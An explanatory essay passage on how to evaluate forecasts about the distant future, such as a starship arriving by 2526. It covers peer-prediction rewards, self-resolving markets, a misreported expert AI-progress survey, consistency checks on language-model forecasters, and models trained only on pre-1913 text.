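| Prizes at random | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

People rewarded for predicting the panel's estimates were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting what would actually happen, and both groups were more accurate than people whose reward didn't depend on their performance. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for predicting actual outcomes did slightly better than the group rewarded for predicting the panel.

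This is a good result, but it doesn't quite test the method as proposed. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the online recruits predicted superforecasters' answers, whereas the method calls for two groups to predict each other. The superforecasters' prizes depended on what actually happened, so the recruits' predictions were still indirectly tied to real outcomes. No panel assessing a claim about 2526 will live to be scored on the outcome. The study's questions also had less than four weeks to run, and 500 years is about 7,000 times as long.

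Karger and colleagues also ran the method properly, with two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimating how policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar. The exercise shows that the procedure can be carried out, but the similarity alone can't show that either team was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

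Lehmann gives an example of how rewarding people for agreeing can discourage them from reporting what they know. Two players see a picture and earn a reward if they type the same label. One of them recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, and so types "lynx". An engineer who knows of an unusual flaw in every starship design would be similarly tempted to leave it out if forecasters were rewarded for agreeing with each other.

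Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. This reasoning seems right for finding an article, but it is less convincing for making a judgement that requires twenty years of experience building engines, or for spotting an error that all 50 learned from the same textbook.

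### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the same idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast is then used in place of the actual outcome. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else earns or loses money depending on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

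Say the forecast stands at 60 percent and a trader raises it to 70. If the final forecast is 80 percent, the trader's payment under the logarithmic rule is

0.8 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.066

If the final forecast is 50 percent, both weights become 0.5 and the trader loses 0.067. The final trader has seen more information than anyone else, which is why that forecast substitutes for the outcome.

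Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, share the same starting beliefs, and hold information that is independent of other traders' information once the true answer is given. The last assumption is unlikely to hold for starships, because people who think about them have mostly read the same few calculations. If those calculations share a mistake, each new trader repeats it, and the market's forecast moves closer to certainty even though nobody has added new evidence.

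*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports an experiment on pairs of otherwise identical markets, one settled by events and the other by the market itself. On average, the two kinds were almost equally accurate. This is encouraging, but the experiment could measure accuracy only because the questions had answers. In the crudest design, where the closing price alone settles the bets, a rich trader could also push the price wherever they liked, and nobody could count on a profit from pushing it back.

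Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes of this general kind and concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend any of them yet. In one simple game that was unusually easy to cheat, players whose pay depended on each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while players on a flat fee were more honest. Another study was designed to test such payments for long-term forecasting, but every group did worse on average than random guessing.

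Lehmann found that it reliably helps just to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most. In one experiment, people who didn't have to pay said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44 percent. A third group, who didn't have to pay but had been told that honesty was rewarded, said 47 percent.

This method works when the respondent knows the answer and is tempted to distort it. A 500-year claim usually has a different problem, because the speaker may sincerely hold a belief that rests on little evidence, and no payment scheme can elicit knowledge that nobody has. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who advocate the method, argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it would be worth having even if it improved only planning one to five years ahead.

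### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Asking people about each other's answers also makes it easy to misreport what they said. In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

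The announcement misreported the experts' answers. The experts were estimating what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. A reader noticed the problem, the blogger titotal published a full explanation, and the institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to pick the rapid scenario.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability the expert gives that scenario. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate, and also sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that every panellist chooses that scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect the rapid scenario to get 23 percent of the vote, but the first thinks it has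 no chance of happening. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may think that candidate is nearly certain to win.

Saying that a scenario is the closest match is also a weaker claim than saying that it came true. The panel had only three scenarios to choose from, so someone might pick "rapid" in a world with no prize-worthy novels because "moderate" was even further from what happened. These problems arose even with a five-year question, careful researchers and hundreds of experts. A report that "experts give a 90 percent chance" of something by 2526 is hard to interpret without knowing what the experts were asked.

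### Checking that the numbers fit

Readers can already compare a forecaster's probabilities for different dates. Suppose someone gives the starship a 10 percent chance within 50 years, 30 percent within 100 and 99 percent within 500. These figures are consistent, since they rise with time, but they imply other claims that the forecaster may not have noticed.

| Period | Chance of arrival, if not before | Average yearly rate |
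|---|---|---|
| 2026–2076 | 10% | 0.21% |
| 2076–2126 | 22% | 0.50% |
| 2126–2526 | 98.6% | 1.06% |

The yearly rate has to double in the second half of the first century, then double again and average that level for the next four hundred years. There may be a good reason to expect this, but if the speaker can't give one, either the 99 percent estimate is too high or the 10 and 30 percent estimates are too low.

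A forecast must also be consistent with the chances the forecaster gives to events that could prevent it. If the same person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that research collapses before 2526, then even certain success without a collapse contributes only 90 percentage points to the 99 percent forecast. The other nine must come from cases with a collapse, so the crew must have a 90 percent chance of arriving in those too. Since this person gives only a 30 percent chance of arrival in the first century, these estimates are consistent only if a collapse is likely to come late.

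A forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other can be made to lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives a crew a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2126 but a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2526 should be willing to buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if a crew arrives by 2126, and to sell one for 50 cents that pays a dollar if a crew arrives by 2526. A bettor who takes both offers gains ten cents immediately. If a crew arrives by 2126, the two payouts cancel out. If it arrives later but before the end of 2526, the bettor gains another dollar. If no crew has arrived by then, neither ticket pays.

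Researchers have used checks like these on language models, which can answer hundreds of related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr showed in 2023 that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the betting argument to score a model by how much money a bettor could make from its contradictions. It includes 900 questions that won't resolve until 2028, arranged in about 3,000 sets of logically related questions, so that anyone can test a model's long-range forecasts years before the answers are known.

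It also tried repairing the forecasts by adjusting each set of answers so that the bettor could no longer profit. This made the models more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. This makes sense, because there are many ways to remove a contradiction, and most of them don't involve learning anything. Two people who put the starship's hazard rate at 0.92 percent and 0.1 percent a year can both pass every consistency test, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

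### Forecasters who stop in 1913

The answers to old forecasting questions are known, but people today know too much to forecast them fairly. A language model trained only on old text avoids this problem. A researcher can ask a model trained on text up to 1913 what will exist by 1963 or 2013 and grade its answers immediately. Late in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on text up to 1913, 1929 and several later dates.

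Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it's 1913 doesn't work as a substitute for training one on older text, because the ordinary model's training data covers later events. Even a model meant to learn only from older text can pick up later knowledge, which researchers call leakage. A library may date a book to 1890 when the scan includes an introduction from 1950. The training that teaches a model to hold a conversation may use examples that contain modern assumptions. If the model can search for documents, the search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened later.

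A few leaked answers can make a model with no forecasting skill appear to have a little. If a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to every question except 10 in 100, which leaked answers let it get exactly right, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.225.

Researchers can also reveal the answer through their choice of question. People now think to ask "Will anyone walk on the Moon by 1970?" because somebody did. Drawing the questions at random from texts of the time, as with old wish lists, would be fairer.

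Done well, this could provide many forecasts with stated probabilities over 50 or 100 years, which long-range forecasting badly lacks. The forecasts would still reflect only what one kind of machine infers from records of the past. A model that failed to predict nuclear power in 1913 might have missed a clue that a good physicist would have caught. The method also can't be extended to the full 500 years, because modern models learn from vastly more text than survives from before 1526, when printing in Europe was less than a century old.

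### Deadlines in stages

Forecasters can also answer the same question for several dates. In 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus asked its users to forecast long-running statistics, such as those on health and energy, for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The early dates give people a reason to take part and provide some results while the forecasters are still around to learn from them.

The noisier the statistic is, the less we can infer about 2122 from those results. For example, one forecaster might expect a quantity to grow by 2 percent a year and another might expect 3 percent, while chance moves it up or down by about 2 percent each year.

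| Date | Gap between the two forecasts | Typical effect of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 2% |
| 2025 | 3% | 3.5% |
| 2032 | 10% | 6% |
| 2052 | 34% | 11% |
| 2122 | 165% | 20% |

At the first two dates, the difference between the forecasts is much smaller than the noise, so the forecaster who is wrong about the century could easily be closer in 2025. By 2052 the difference is about three times the noise, and the result begins to be informative, provided growth is steady. An invention that changed the growth rate in 2080 would make both forecasts wrong, and no test at an earlier date could reveal this. A further difficulty is that, in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range views.

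Stages are more useful when the final event can't happen without them. For the starship, the obvious stage is departure. If no crew has left by 2441, 85 years before the deadline, a ship will have to average more than 5 percent of light speed to arrive in time. People in 2441 will be able to check whether anyone has an engine capable of that.
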